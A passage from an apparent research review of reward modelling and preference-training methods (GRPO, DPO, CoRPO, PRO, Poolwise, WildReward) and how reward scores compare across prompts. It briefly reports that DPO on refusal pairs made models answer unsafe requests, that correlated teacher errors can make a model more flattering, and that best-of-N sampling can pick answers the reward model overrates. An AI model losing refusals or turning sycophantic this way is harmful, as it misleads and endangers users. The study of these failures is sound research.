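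Niu and colleagues argue that scores from Bradley–Terry reward models are inherently unstable, because training never stops widening the gap between the two scores in a pair. Ranks between 0 and 1 can't spread this way, and with ranks, one extreme score can't shrink the differences among the others.

Their writing experiments test this fairly directly by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on either a reward model's scores or the ranks derived from them. Using ranks instead of scores raised the overall result on a writing benchmark from 72.88 to 73.64 with one reward model and from 73.12 to 74.71 with another. The gains were small but appeared in all six kinds of writing with both reward models. The result reached 81.33 with a new reward model that ranks several responses together, but mostly because that reward model is a better judge.

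GRPO had already removed the level and unit of the scores in these experiments, even though the paper's title contrasts "absolute" with "relative". The results therefore show only that the relative sizes of gaps within a group were too noisy to help. They don't test whether gaps comparable across prompts would help.

On maths problems, Niu and colleagues' main method added ranks to a right-or-wrong reward and scored two to three points higher than GRPO. Judging the quality of answers may account for less than half of this gain. In an ablation, GRPO averaged 36.3% and the full method 38.0%, while a version that ranked right answers above wrong ones but otherwise ranked at random averaged 37.5%. With groups of 16 answers, GRPO and the ranking method both averaged 55.4%.

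The maths method also depends on a fixed standard. It places every correct answer above every incorrect one and never gives a correct answer more than a negligible negative advantage. Still, replacing the group-mean baseline with a fixed number reduced accuracy and made training unstable, which is evidence for relative baselines in long runs.

### Explaining the conflicting results

The accuracy of the measured gaps explains some of the conflict. Viano and colleagues proved that, with a suitable λ, the margin method's shortfall from the best policy is at most of order

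$$\sqrt{C\cdot\min\{E_{\text{choices}},\,E_{\text{ratings}}\}}$$

where C measures how well the data cover the responses that a policy might give. E_ratings is the average squared difference between the rated gap and the true gap. E_choices is an error bound for DPO, which shrinks as the number of comparisons grows but rises exponentially with the range of possible rewards. Ratings should therefore help most when comparisons are few, some gaps are very large and the ratings are accurate.

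To be accurate here, ratings must also use the same unit on every prompt. If a rater takes two points off for both a dangerous dose and a spelling mistake, E_ratings can be large even though every pair is in the right order. Such ratings work well for ranking but poorly for regression. Payments may come closer to a common unit, which could explain why they helped with whole-model preferences while ranks beat raw scores in the writing experiments.

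Accurate reward gaps alone weren't enough in Sun and colleagues' experiments, but inaccurate scores hurt results far more than the choice of loss did. When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on its own fresh responses, scored by the true reward model, it beat its starting point about 78% of the time with either regression or soft labels. When the scores came from a reward model fitted to choices, it did so only 57% of the time with either method.

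Results also depend on the benchmark, because the size of a preference matters for trade-offs between prompts, and a benchmark that counts each prompt as one win or loss gives no extra credit for fixing the prompt with the highest stakes. A more direct test would train a model three times on the same pairs with the same tuned loss, using the measured preference gaps in the first run, the same gaps shuffled among the pairs in the second, and a constant gap in the third. If the measured gaps did best on a test that weights prompts by their stakes, the gain would have to come from the size of each pair's preference.

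## Training experiments with wrong or weak candidates

Most of the experiments so far used candidates of mixed quality. Other researchers have deliberately trained models on responses that were all wrong, or all weaker than what the model could already produce. Some of these models got worse, while others improved as much as models trained on far better data.

### CoRPO's correctness threshold

Garg and colleagues tested CoRPO, their method for never giving a failed response a positive advantage, by training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to check other models' work. The model saw a question with one correct and one incorrect solution and rated each solution −2, −1, 1 or 2, depending on how confident it was that the solution was correct. Its reward depended on the gap between the two ratings:

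| Correct solution's rating minus the incorrect one's | Reward |
|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 1 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.5 |
| 0 to −2 | −1 |
| −3 or −4 | −2 |

They set CoRPO's threshold at zero, so its baseline never fell below that. The researchers trained separate models on coding and maths problems and tested each model on both:

| Trained on | Tested on | Average accuracy, GRPO | Average accuracy, CoRPO | Right at least once in 16 tries, GRPO | Right at least once in 16 tries, CoRPO |
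|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% | 87.8% | 87.2% |
| Maths | Maths | 63.0% | 61.5% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Coding | Maths | 60.2% | 61.7% | 88.8% | 90.1% |
| Maths | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% | 83.4% | 83.9% |

GRPO did slightly better on the kind of problem it was trained on, and CoRPO did slightly better on the other kind. But the tests had only 157 maths questions and 196 coding questions, so the gain from 88.8% to 90.1% is about two questions. Other choices, such as the rating scale, mattered far more. When the researchers replaced a 0-to-10 scale with the four ratings above, CoRPO's average accuracy in its training domain rose from 37% to 56%.

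Garg and colleagues give two explanations for CoRPO's gains. It stops reinforcing failures, and it avoids overestimating advantages in small groups. They show that GRPO has both problems. They measured overestimation by treating the average reward over 128 responses as the policy's true average. GRPO overestimated advantages in nearly half of its small groups, while CoRPO never did so on medium and hard tasks. But CoRPO fixes both problems by raising the baseline, and no experiment separates the two effects. The higher baseline also shifts training toward suppressing responses in general. Early in training, positive advantages contributed about 0.3 times as much to CoRPO's loss as negative ones, while the two contributed about equally in GRPO.

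An experiment with right-or-wrong rewards would help to separate the explanations. With only two possible rewards, a failure can never score above its group's mean, so GRPO never reinforces failures. If CoRPO still did better, the gain would have to come from something other than avoiding that reinforcement.

### When DPO lowers both responses

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed that DPO can make the preferred response less likely even when training uses one prompt and two one-word answers. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. After initial training on the preferred words, the model was trained with DPO to prefer one word to another.

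When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, and words including "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely. Other cases were harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the lost probability went to variants such as "yes".

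The explanation lies in how a model chooses words. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers h, and each possible next word z has its own list w_z. The word's logit is the dot product w_z · h. DPO moves h in the direction of the preferred word's list minus the rejected word's, so each logit changes in proportion to

$$w_z\cdot(w_{\text{preferred}}-w_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose each list has one number: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h by −1 − (−1.5) = 0.5. The logit of "No" then falls by 0.5 and that of "Never" by 0.75, so "No" gains on "Never" as intended. But the logit of "Yes" rises by 0.5, because "No" and "Never" are so similar that the difference between them points toward "Yes".

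For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure this similarity with a score:

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

H_w is the sum of the model's internal states over the words of the preferred response, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected response. In the experiments, pairs with high scores contributed most to the drop in the probability of preferred responses.

They then used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Removing the pairs with the highest similarity scores prevented these drops, and worked better than adding a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred response.

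These results come from small, old models, and later methods do better. PRO, by Guo and colleagues, restores the part of DPO's penalty that covers unlabelled responses. Computing this penalty for every possible response would be impractical, so PRO treats all the unlabelled ones as a single response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones. In training runs on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, DPO's responses grew much longer and its win rate fell as training continued. PRO kept length and win rate steady and raised the probability of the preferred responses.

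Guo and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, trying several values of β for each method. On IFEval, which tests following explicit instructions, PRO's accuracy was 29.0%, compared with 19.2% for DPO. On ARC, a set of science questions, PRO scored 61.3% and DPO 61.8%. Controlling the probabilities barely lowered the ARC score, and it may have helped a lot with following instructions.

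PRO can also learn from labels on single responses. In one test, the researchers discarded 99% of the responses labelled "desired", which left about a hundred undesired responses for each desired one. With the original penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model produced repetitive nonsense and won 5.6% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses. With a penalty seven times as strong, it won 57.2%, compared with 53.4% when trained on all the data. A model can apparently learn mostly from responses to avoid if the penalty is strong enough. But "desired" meant only that a response had won its original comparison, so the labels didn't show whether it was good.

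### Training on wrong answers only

In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) chose four tasks on which some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. For example, if the shortest route through a network has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than one of 11. They sampled ten answers to each question, removed the correct ones, and asked language models which of the rest were better. They then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 4,000 pairs of wrong answers.

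In the best cases, 7.0% of the answers became correct, and the answers that were still wrong moved 9.0% closer to the truth. The model's confidence also became a better guide to its accuracy. Each task had about 60 test questions or fewer, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The preferences were noisy. When Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 compared two wrong answers directly, they picked the better one only about half the time. When they scored the answers instead, and the researchers kept only the tenth of pairs with the largest score gaps, accuracy rose to 56% and 59%. The size of the gaps therefore helped in choosing which pairs to train on, even though DPO did not use it afterwards.

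### Weak responses paired with weaker ones

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, provide the best evidence that both responses can be weak. They started from the version of Tülu 3 8B that had learned from example answers but not yet from preferences. Tülu's developers had used models with up to 72 billion parameters to write responses, and GPT-4o to judge them. Geng and colleagues used two small models from the same family and simply labelled the larger one's response as better. This table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks:

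| Data used for DPO | Score of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original preference data | Various stronger models | 63.0 |

The small Qwen models' responses worked as well as Tülu's original data, although GPT-4o rated their preferred responses lower on average (3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for Tülu's).

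A model that is weak on average can still be strong at particular tasks. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.1% on the MATH problems, about twice the 31.2% at which the model in training started, so the trained model's rise to 42.6% could partly be imitation. But on IFEval, the Qwen model scored only 64.0%, while the model in training rose from 71.3% to 78.6%.

Another experiment produced a gain that could not have come from imitating a better model. Llama 3.1 8B learned to prefer its own responses to those of the 3-billion-parameter version, and its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate the preferred responses instead lowered the score to 62.7, and reversing the preferences lowered it to 63.2. The gain was small, but the result depended on which response was preferred.

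Geng and colleagues also built 21 datasets, one from each pair of seven Qwen models. Larger quality gaps between the paired responses led to better results, but only up to an average gap of about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Improving the preferred responses also stopped helping once they were about as good as the trained model's own.

A simpler test shows that such pairs can teach a model to do more of something without teaching it how much is enough. Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Imitating responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. Training the model with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised it to 81.1, so that nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the preference reduced it to 1.1, and pairs in which both responses had three headings had almost no effect. This limitation could matter for length, caution or friendliness,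 which can all be excessive, but it doesn't matter for accuracy, since an answer can't be too accurate.

### Why the difference can carry the signal

To explain their results, Geng and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which a student and two teachers answer yes-or-no questions. Each is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on its angle from the correct direction. Accuracy falls linearly from 100% at 0° to 50% at 90°, so a student that is right 80% of the time is 36° away, and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time are 54° and 72° away.

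The student learns to prefer the better teacher's answers to the worse one's. On average, each training step moves it in the direction

$$v=\theta_c-\theta_r$$

where θ_c and θ_r are the directions of the better and worse teachers, both with length one. The better teacher is closer to the correct direction, so v points partly toward it, even when both teachers are worse than the student. Whether the student improves also depends on everyone's errors. Let a₀, a_c and a_r be the angles of the student and the two teachers, and let e₀, e_c and e_r be the parts of their directions that are perpendicular to the correct one. The student improves at first if

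$$(\cos a_c-\cos a_r)\,\sin^2 a_0 \;>\; \cos a_0\;\, e_0\cdot(e_c-e_r)$$

The left side is the useful signal, and the right side measures how far training pushes the student into mistakes it already makes. With many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so the right side is close to zero. Geng and colleagues prove that with the accuracies above and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly chosen pairs of teachers can improve the student.

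The condition fails when the better teacher's errors point the same way as the student's and the worse teacher's errors are unrelated to them. The left side is then about 0.10 and the right side about 0.38, and the student gets worse from the first step. For example, a model that tends to flatter users could become more flattering if the preferred responses come from a more capable model with the same tendency.

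The theorem explains the direction of the change better than its size. If the errors of the student and both teachers are unrelated, the student's accuracy can rise from 80% to at most 80.2%, and with long enough training it falls to 57%, below both teachers. But if the two teachers make the same kinds of mistakes, and the worse one just makes more of them, most of their errors cancel in v and the student can reach 87%. This may be why pairs of models from the same family work so well, although the experiments didn't test it.

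### Groups in which every reward ties

GRPO assigns zero advantage to every answer in a group when all are right or all are wrong, so it learns nothing from either kind of group. A method that does learn from such a group must therefore use some information about the absolute level of reward.

*NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds an imaginary response with the highest possible reward when calculating the mean and standard deviation of a group's rewards. In a group of G answers that are all wrong, each answer gets an advantage of −1/√G, or about −0.35 in a group of eight. When all the answers are right, every advantage is still zero, because the imaginary response earns the same reward as the others. The method also limits negative updates more tightly than positive ones to keep training stable.

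The gains for a 7-billion-parameter maths model were modest. Its single-attempt accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a hard maths competition, was 10.9%, compared with 10.0% under GRPO. On a set of 500 MATH problems, it was 76.7%, compared with 76.2%. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 60.0% of the AIME problems at least once, compared with 53.3% under both GRPO and DAPO, a GRPO variant that drops tied groups. That is a difference of two problems out of 30.

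Nie and colleagues tested a simpler rule that gives every right answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, sampling four answers per question. Accuracy with this rule averaged 73.8% over seven runs, compared with 28.4% for GRPO and 25.5% before training.

This 45-point difference probably overstates the benefit, because much of it may reflect learning to give answers in the expected format or length. When the researchers sampled answers to 200 of the questions, allowing up to 512 tokens each, the model already got 81.4% right before training. GRPO raised this to 85.3% and the fixed advantages to 93.2%. With groups of eight, in which ties are less common, GRPO reached 81.7% in the main test and the fixed advantages 85.8%. On MATH problems with groups of eight, the fixed advantages did worse than GRPO, at 29.3% compared with 32.3%.

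As the theory predicts, fixed advantages didn't improve a 2-billion-parameter model that almost never solved most of the problems. They can also destabilise training. Nan and colleagues found that giving wrong answers an advantage of −1 and right answers +0.1 sometimes made a model's performance collapse.

All-right groups become more common as models improve. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, trained two Qwen3 models only on problems that the model had solved in all eight attempts before training. They compared several ways to create differences in reward. This table shows average scores on eight benchmarks:

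| Method | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Add three imaginary zero rewards | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Add right solutions with a wrong final answer | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Add wrong solutions written by the model | 31.5 | 41.2 |

Adding zero rewards gives every right answer the same positive advantage. This helped the smaller model but hurt the larger one. When a model nearly always answers correctly, it has little left to improve, so the update may mostly reinforce whichever solutions it happened to sample.

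Changing only the final answer of a correct solution performed worse than GRPO for both models. Because all tokens in a response share one advantage, training suppressed the correct reasoning along with the wrong answer. Asking the model to write a wrong solution from scratch, which puts mistakes in the reasoning too, worked best.

The remedies need different information about level:

| Remedy | What it applies to | Absolute information it needs |
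|---|---|---|
| Removing similar pairs | DPO | None |
| PRO | DPO | None |
| Larger groups, or resampling until rewards differ | Tied groups | None |
| CoRPO | Groups with a mean below the threshold | The lowest acceptable reward |
| NGRPO | All-wrong groups, and mixed groups to a lesser degree | The highest possible reward |
| Fixed +1 and −1 | All groups | Whether each answer is right |
| Imaginary zero rewards | All-right groups | That every answer is right |
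| Wrong solutions written by the model | All-right groups | That the original answers are right and the new ones wrong |

A program that checks answers provides all this information without extra work. A reward model trained on comparisons doesn't, because its training doesn't determine the overall level of its scores. To use such scores with any of the last five remedies, a developer would first have to find out which score marks an acceptable response.

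### When bad candidates teach and when they mislead

If DPO lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, the result depends on which responses become more likely instead. When Razin and colleagues trained models on pairs of refusals to unsafe requests, the models shifted toward harmful answers, because many of the alternatives to a refusal are worse. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu to prefer responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions. Both responses became less likely, and Tülu ended up worse than it started. The researchers suspect that training suppressed responses much better than Tülu's own.

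When both responses are weak, the probability they lose is more likely to go to something good. This fits Viano and colleagues' argument that a policy should forget both responses if both are bad. It is still a hypothesis, because Geng and colleagues don't report where the probability went when they trained on weak pairs. A large quality gap between the responses can also make up for the danger of suppressing good ones. For example, Tülu improved when it trained on the 72-billion-parameter model's responses paired with those of much smaller models.

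The difference between the candidates also has to point toward better responses that the policy can already produce at least occasionally. Suppose two answers to a parent's question about medicine both name an overdose. Training may move the model toward a safe dose if the preferred answer names the smaller one, but if the answers differ only in tone, the model learns about tone. Even the pair with different doses doesn't indicate where to stop, so, as with the bold headings, a model that learns only that less medicine is better could go past the safe dose to one too small to work.

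## Tests of reward models across prompts

Developers also use reward models outside reinforcement learning, often in ways that compare scores across prompts. When they filter a dataset, they choose among responses to all the prompts. If a chatbot withholds answers below a certain score, that score has to mean the same thing for every question. To draw extra samples for the prompts with the worst answers so far, a developer has to compare scores across prompts.

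Common benchmarks don't test how a reward model's scores compare across prompts. RewardBench, for example, measures how often a model gives the better of two responses to the same prompt the higher score. Adding a different constant to each prompt's scores changes neither this measure nor the Bradley–Terry loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends an extra calibration step, which turns scores into probabilities, before using a reward model to block unsafe answers or pass hard questions to another system.

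### Selecting the best 30% of a pool

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed Poolwise to test selection across prompts. A reward model scores every response in a pool, and the researchers average the human ratings of the 30% that score highest. They report accuracy within prompts separately.

The main pool came from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. It had 378 prompts with four responses each, and each reward model selected 454 of the 1,512 responses. Random selection would give an average rating of 2.83, and selecting by the ratings themselves would give 3.73. The responses selected by six existing reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged between 3.20 and 3.33.

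To test how much this depended on the level of the scores, the researchers generated 12 more responses to each prompt and subtracted the average score of those responses from the scores of the four candidates. This doesn't change the ranking within a prompt, but it can change which responses are selected. Suppose the responses to one prompt have ratings of 4 and 3 and scores of 9 and 7, while the responses to another have ratings of 2 and 1 and scores of 5 and 4. Selecting the two highest scores takes both responses to the first prompt, with an average rating of 3.5. Subtracting each prompt's mean score gives 1 and −1 for the first prompt and 0.5 and −0.5 for the second, so the selection now contains the better response to each prompt, with an average rating of 3.

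All six models selected worse responses after the subtraction:

| Reward model | Learned from | Average rating before (approximate) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | Comparisons | 3.27 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | Comparisons | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| Tülu 3 | Comparisons | 3.20 | −0.15 |
| URM | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 |
| DPA | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 |

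The first model lost about three-quarters of its advantage over random selection. Half of its selected responses changed, and the new ones were rated 2.65 on average, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced.

The three models trained on comparisons lost about twice as much on average as the other three. The training loss for the comparison-trained models doesn't depend on the level of their scores, but the level they ended up with was clearly useful.

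The result mostly held in other tests. Two general-purpose models that rated the same responses, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.10 and 0.22. On prompts with explicit instructions, the share of selected responses that passed an automatic check fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six reward models. On news summaries, quality clearly fell for four of the six reward models.

### Training with and without the level

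Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained reward models that differed only in what they learned about level. If the n responses to a prompt have scores r_j and ratings h_j, with means r̄ and h̄, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (r_j-h_j)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j\big[(r_j-\bar r)-(h_j-\bar h)\big]^2+(\bar r-\bar h)^2$$

The first part depends only on the gaps between responses to the same prompt, and the second only on their overall level. One model learned from both parts, another from the first part alone, and a third from both parts with the mean ratings shuffled among the prompts. The researchers trained each model five times on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts and tested it on 1,123 others.

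| | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within prompts, with the level | 73.4% | 75.3% |
| Accuracy within prompts, without the level | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Gain in selected rating over training without the level | 0.095 | 0.118 |
| Gain in selected rating over training with shuffled levels | 0.122 | 0.111 |

A developer who chose between the first two models by accuracy within prompts would pick the one that selects worse responses. The gains are small on a scale from 0 to 4, but they appeared in every run. They may be slightly inflated because the researchers tuned the training settings for a model that learned the level and reused those settings for the others.

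In a similar experiment with pairs from HelpSteer2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned the level chose responses that were rated 0.18 higher than those chosen by a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same pairs. The researchers had tuned both methods equally. A model can therefore learn something about level from comparisons, but it learns more from ratings.

### How comparisons can teach a model about level

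A likely explanation is that one network scores the responses to every prompt. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that developers typically compare each response only once, which is far too little to estimate a separate score for each. A reward model works because it learns a single function of prompt and response features, which it can apply to responses that nobody has compared.

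Suppose a reward model learns from comparisons to score accurate answers 3 points higher than inaccurate ones. It applies the same rule to every prompt, so if all four answers to a question are inaccurate, none gets those 3 points. Adding 3 points to all four scores wouldn't change the loss, so training doesn't teach the model to make that correction.

One Poolwise experiment fits this explanation. Replacing every prompt with the same generic instruction lowered the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. The part of the average score that tracks human ratings therefore seems to depend on how well responses fit their prompts, not just on how well written they are. The mismatch between the generic instruction and the responses may also have made the models' scores less reliable.

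Some of the reward models may have learned about level from HelpSteer itself. ArmoRM and DPA trained on its ratings, and Skywork's developers built the V2 training set from data that included HelpSteer. However, Tülu 3's reward model had no documented exposure to the dataset and still lost 0.15 when the researchers removed the level.

The level of a reward model's scores on a prompt can be useful and still contain a lot of noise, because the loss doesn't correct the features the network starts with that depend only on the prompt. On HelpSteer2, people's average ratings hardly differed between prompts, but 34–64% of the variation in the six models' scores was between prompts. Most of the reward models tested also scored responses to longer prompts clearly lower, although people's ratings did not clearly differ with prompt length.

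### What the test leaves open

A score cut-off that works on one dataset may fail on another. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26–35% in the other half but 46–60% on HelpSteer2. Developers can use the scores to rank a pool of responses, but they need to recalibrate the cut-off for each new source of data.

Selecting by raw score also changes which prompts remain in the dataset. Removing the level moved 28 to 91 of the 454 places to the third of prompts with the worst-rated candidates. Someone who wants a model to practise on hard prompts may prefer removing the level, even if the selected responses are worse on average.

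The researchers found no benefit from better selection in a trained model. They filtered a dataset once by raw scores and once by scores without the level, then used DPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each selection. Each model won 50–51% of comparisons with the model it started from, and neither beat the other. This test could easily have missed a benefit, because the training barely improved either model and the judges often changed their answer when the two responses swapped places. DPO also learns only from differences within a prompt. Training a model to imitate the selected responses would be a better test, because their quality would matter directly.

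### Fixing a zero

Even when scores are comparable between prompts, they don't show which responses are acceptable unless some score, such as zero, has a fixed meaning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) added one constant to all of the InstructGPT reward model's scores so that human-written answers averaged zero. A positive score then meant that a response scored above the average human-written answer. But the constant was the same for every prompt, so it couldn't correct scores that were too high on some prompts relative to others.

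Centering scores is still common, but now mainly to stop them from drifting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting a running mean. The *TRL documentation*, which covers a common training toolkit from Hugging Face, describes an optional penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in a pair. This pulls the mean score for each prompt toward zero. If one prompt's responses score 3 and 1 and another's score −1 and −3, the penalty pushes both pairs toward 1 and −1. A strong penalty could therefore erase the level that proved useful in Poolwise. The penalty is off by default, and the documentation's example gives it a weight of only 0.01.

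Labels on single responses can give zero a meaning that applies to every prompt. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked annotators to mark each response as safe or unsafe, and also to choose the more harmful response in each pair. They then trained a cost model C with the loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C_w-C_l)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_wC_w)+\log\sigma(s_lC_l)\big]$$

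where w is the more harmful response, l is the less harmful one, and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual comparison loss. The second pushes unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, as if annotators had compared each response with an imaginary one exactly on the boundary.

Reinforcement learning then maximises a separate helpfulness reward while keeping the average cost at or below zero. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to meet this limit, but used the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that. A very safe response can therefore offset a dangerous one, though developers can tighten the limit.

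*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Four responses to a prompt have four labels but form six pairs, so a harmless response might get an unsafe score just because it ranked below even safer ones. The paper shows a response that annotators marked as safe but that received a cost of 0.80, and proposes training on the labels alone.

The counting argument doesn't fit the loss above, which includes both labels each time it includes a pair. The comparisons and labels also don't have to conflict, since for two safe responses, costs of −1 and −3 can satisfy both the comparison and the labels. A real network may still fail to satisfy both, and the example suggests it does. But training on labels alone would discard information about which of two unsafe responses is worse.

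### Letting annotators reject every answer

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, set the zero point of the reward scale by adding an option to reject all the responses. They treat this option as an extra response whose reward is always zero, much as Frick and colleagues do for votes that both responses are bad. A response with a reward of zero is as likely to be chosen as the reject option, so a positive reward means that the response is acceptable.

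Rho and Lee used this zero to study best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates N answers and shows the one with the highest score. In their simulation, a small model wrote movie reviews, and a review counted as acceptable if another model rated its sentiment as positive. Across 1,000 prompts, the selected answer was unacceptable but scored above zero 104 times with one sample and 210 times with 32. The average quality of the selected answers also rose, but on hard prompts, more samples gave the reward model more chances to overrate a bad answer.

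The proposed remedy is to raise the threshold as the number of samples grows. Suppose 90% of answers to hard prompts score below zero. With 32 samples, the chance that all of them score below zero is about 3%, so the system would nearly always find an answer that seems acceptable. To raise this chance to 90%, the threshold must be high enough that 99.7% of single answers fall below it, since 0.997³² is about 0.9. Using such thresholds and checking after 16 samples whether to stop reduced the number of mistakes from 210 to 63, with little loss in average quality. Alternatively, keeping the threshold at zero and stopping at the first acceptable answer made generation about 22% faster.

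This zero means "acceptable for this prompt", and people may tolerate more mistakes in a poem than in medical advice. A prompt-specific standard is right for deciding whether to show an answer. However, a poem and a piece of medical advice that both get a reward of 2 aren't necessarily equally good by any common standard, so these scores are less suitable for filtering a dataset.

### Comparing answers to different questions

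Comparing responses to different prompts also helps determine level. If a chain of such comparisons connects all the prompts, the Bradley–Terry loss leaves only one constant free for all of them, instead of a separate one for each prompt.

Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, showed people and ChatGPT two responses to different prompts and asked which better answered its prompt. When both responses had won their original comparisons, or both had lost, the annotators preferred one 71% of the time. When one had won and the other had lost, they preferred the loser 19% of the time and called the two equal 28% of the time. This is direct evidence that "chosen" and "rejected" labels are a poor guide to how good a response is.

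People agreed somewhat less often about comparisons across prompts than within them. For summaries, agreement was 62% across prompts and 69% within them. For dialogues, it was 69% and 70%. The researchers expect comparisons to be harder when the prompts are very different, such as one about cooking fried rice and one about stealing a neighbour's wifi.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with joint preference optimization (JPO), which extends DPO to these comparisons. JPO's win rate against the datasets' reference answers was 5.2 points higher than DPO's on summaries and 3.3 points higher on dialogues. JPO trained on twice as many comparisons as DPO for these results, but it still led by 4.2 points on summaries when both used the same number.

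This gain may not come from learning about level. JPO replaces the probability of a response with the joint probability of the prompt and the response, which changes DPO's implicit reward to

$$\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x,y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x,y)}=\hat r_\theta(x,y)+\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}$$

The last term depends only on the prompt. The model can satisfy a comparison between two prompts by making one prompt more likely, which doesn't by itself change how it answers either. Comparisons across prompts may help mainly because they are more varied or because annotators find some of them easier.

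Sun, Shen and Ton give a reason why comparisons across prompts could be easier. Rewards usually differ more between responses to different prompts than between responses to the same prompt, and annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with η at 1, and rewards for each prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Annotators would pick the better of two responses to the same prompt about 73% of the time. If the prompts' average rewards are also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, annotators would pick the better response about 78% of the time across prompts.

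In their experiments, reward models trained on comparisons across prompts selected better responses than those trained on the same number of comparisons within prompts. The advantage was largest when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality and shrank when they differed widely. But another reward model labeled the comparisons, and it was equally reliable within and across prompts for a given difference in reward. The lower agreement on summaries suggests that people may not be equally reliable at both.

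### WildReward and feedback from users

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, built a reward model specifically so that its scores would be comparable between prompts. They used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had a language model infer from each user's next message how satisfied the user was. This produced about 186,000 responses with labels from 1 (the user rejected the response) to 4 (the user was clearly satisfied). For each response, the reward model predicts the probability that the label exceeds 1, 2 and 3, and its score is

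$$R=1+P(\text{label}>1)+P(\text{label}>2)+P(\text{label}>3)$$

This is the expected label, so a score of 3 has the same meaning for every prompt.

User satisfaction is not always a good standard, because people also complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels affected by this problem. Without that correction, their 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on pairs where refusing was the better response.

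To test scores across prompts, the researchers used 948 other WildChat responses and measured how often a response that pleased its user scored higher than one that didn't. WildReward did much better than several reward models trained on comparisons. However, the test labels were made from the same source and by the same method as its training labels, and each prompt had only one response. A model could therefore do well partly by recognising the kinds of prompts that lead to complaints.

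Poolwise provides a more independent test because its ratings came from HelpSteer's annotators. The responses selected by the 8-billion-parameter WildReward had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six other reward models, and removing the level lowered that average by 0.165. Training for comparability across prompts gave WildReward no clear advantage on this test over models trained only on comparisons.
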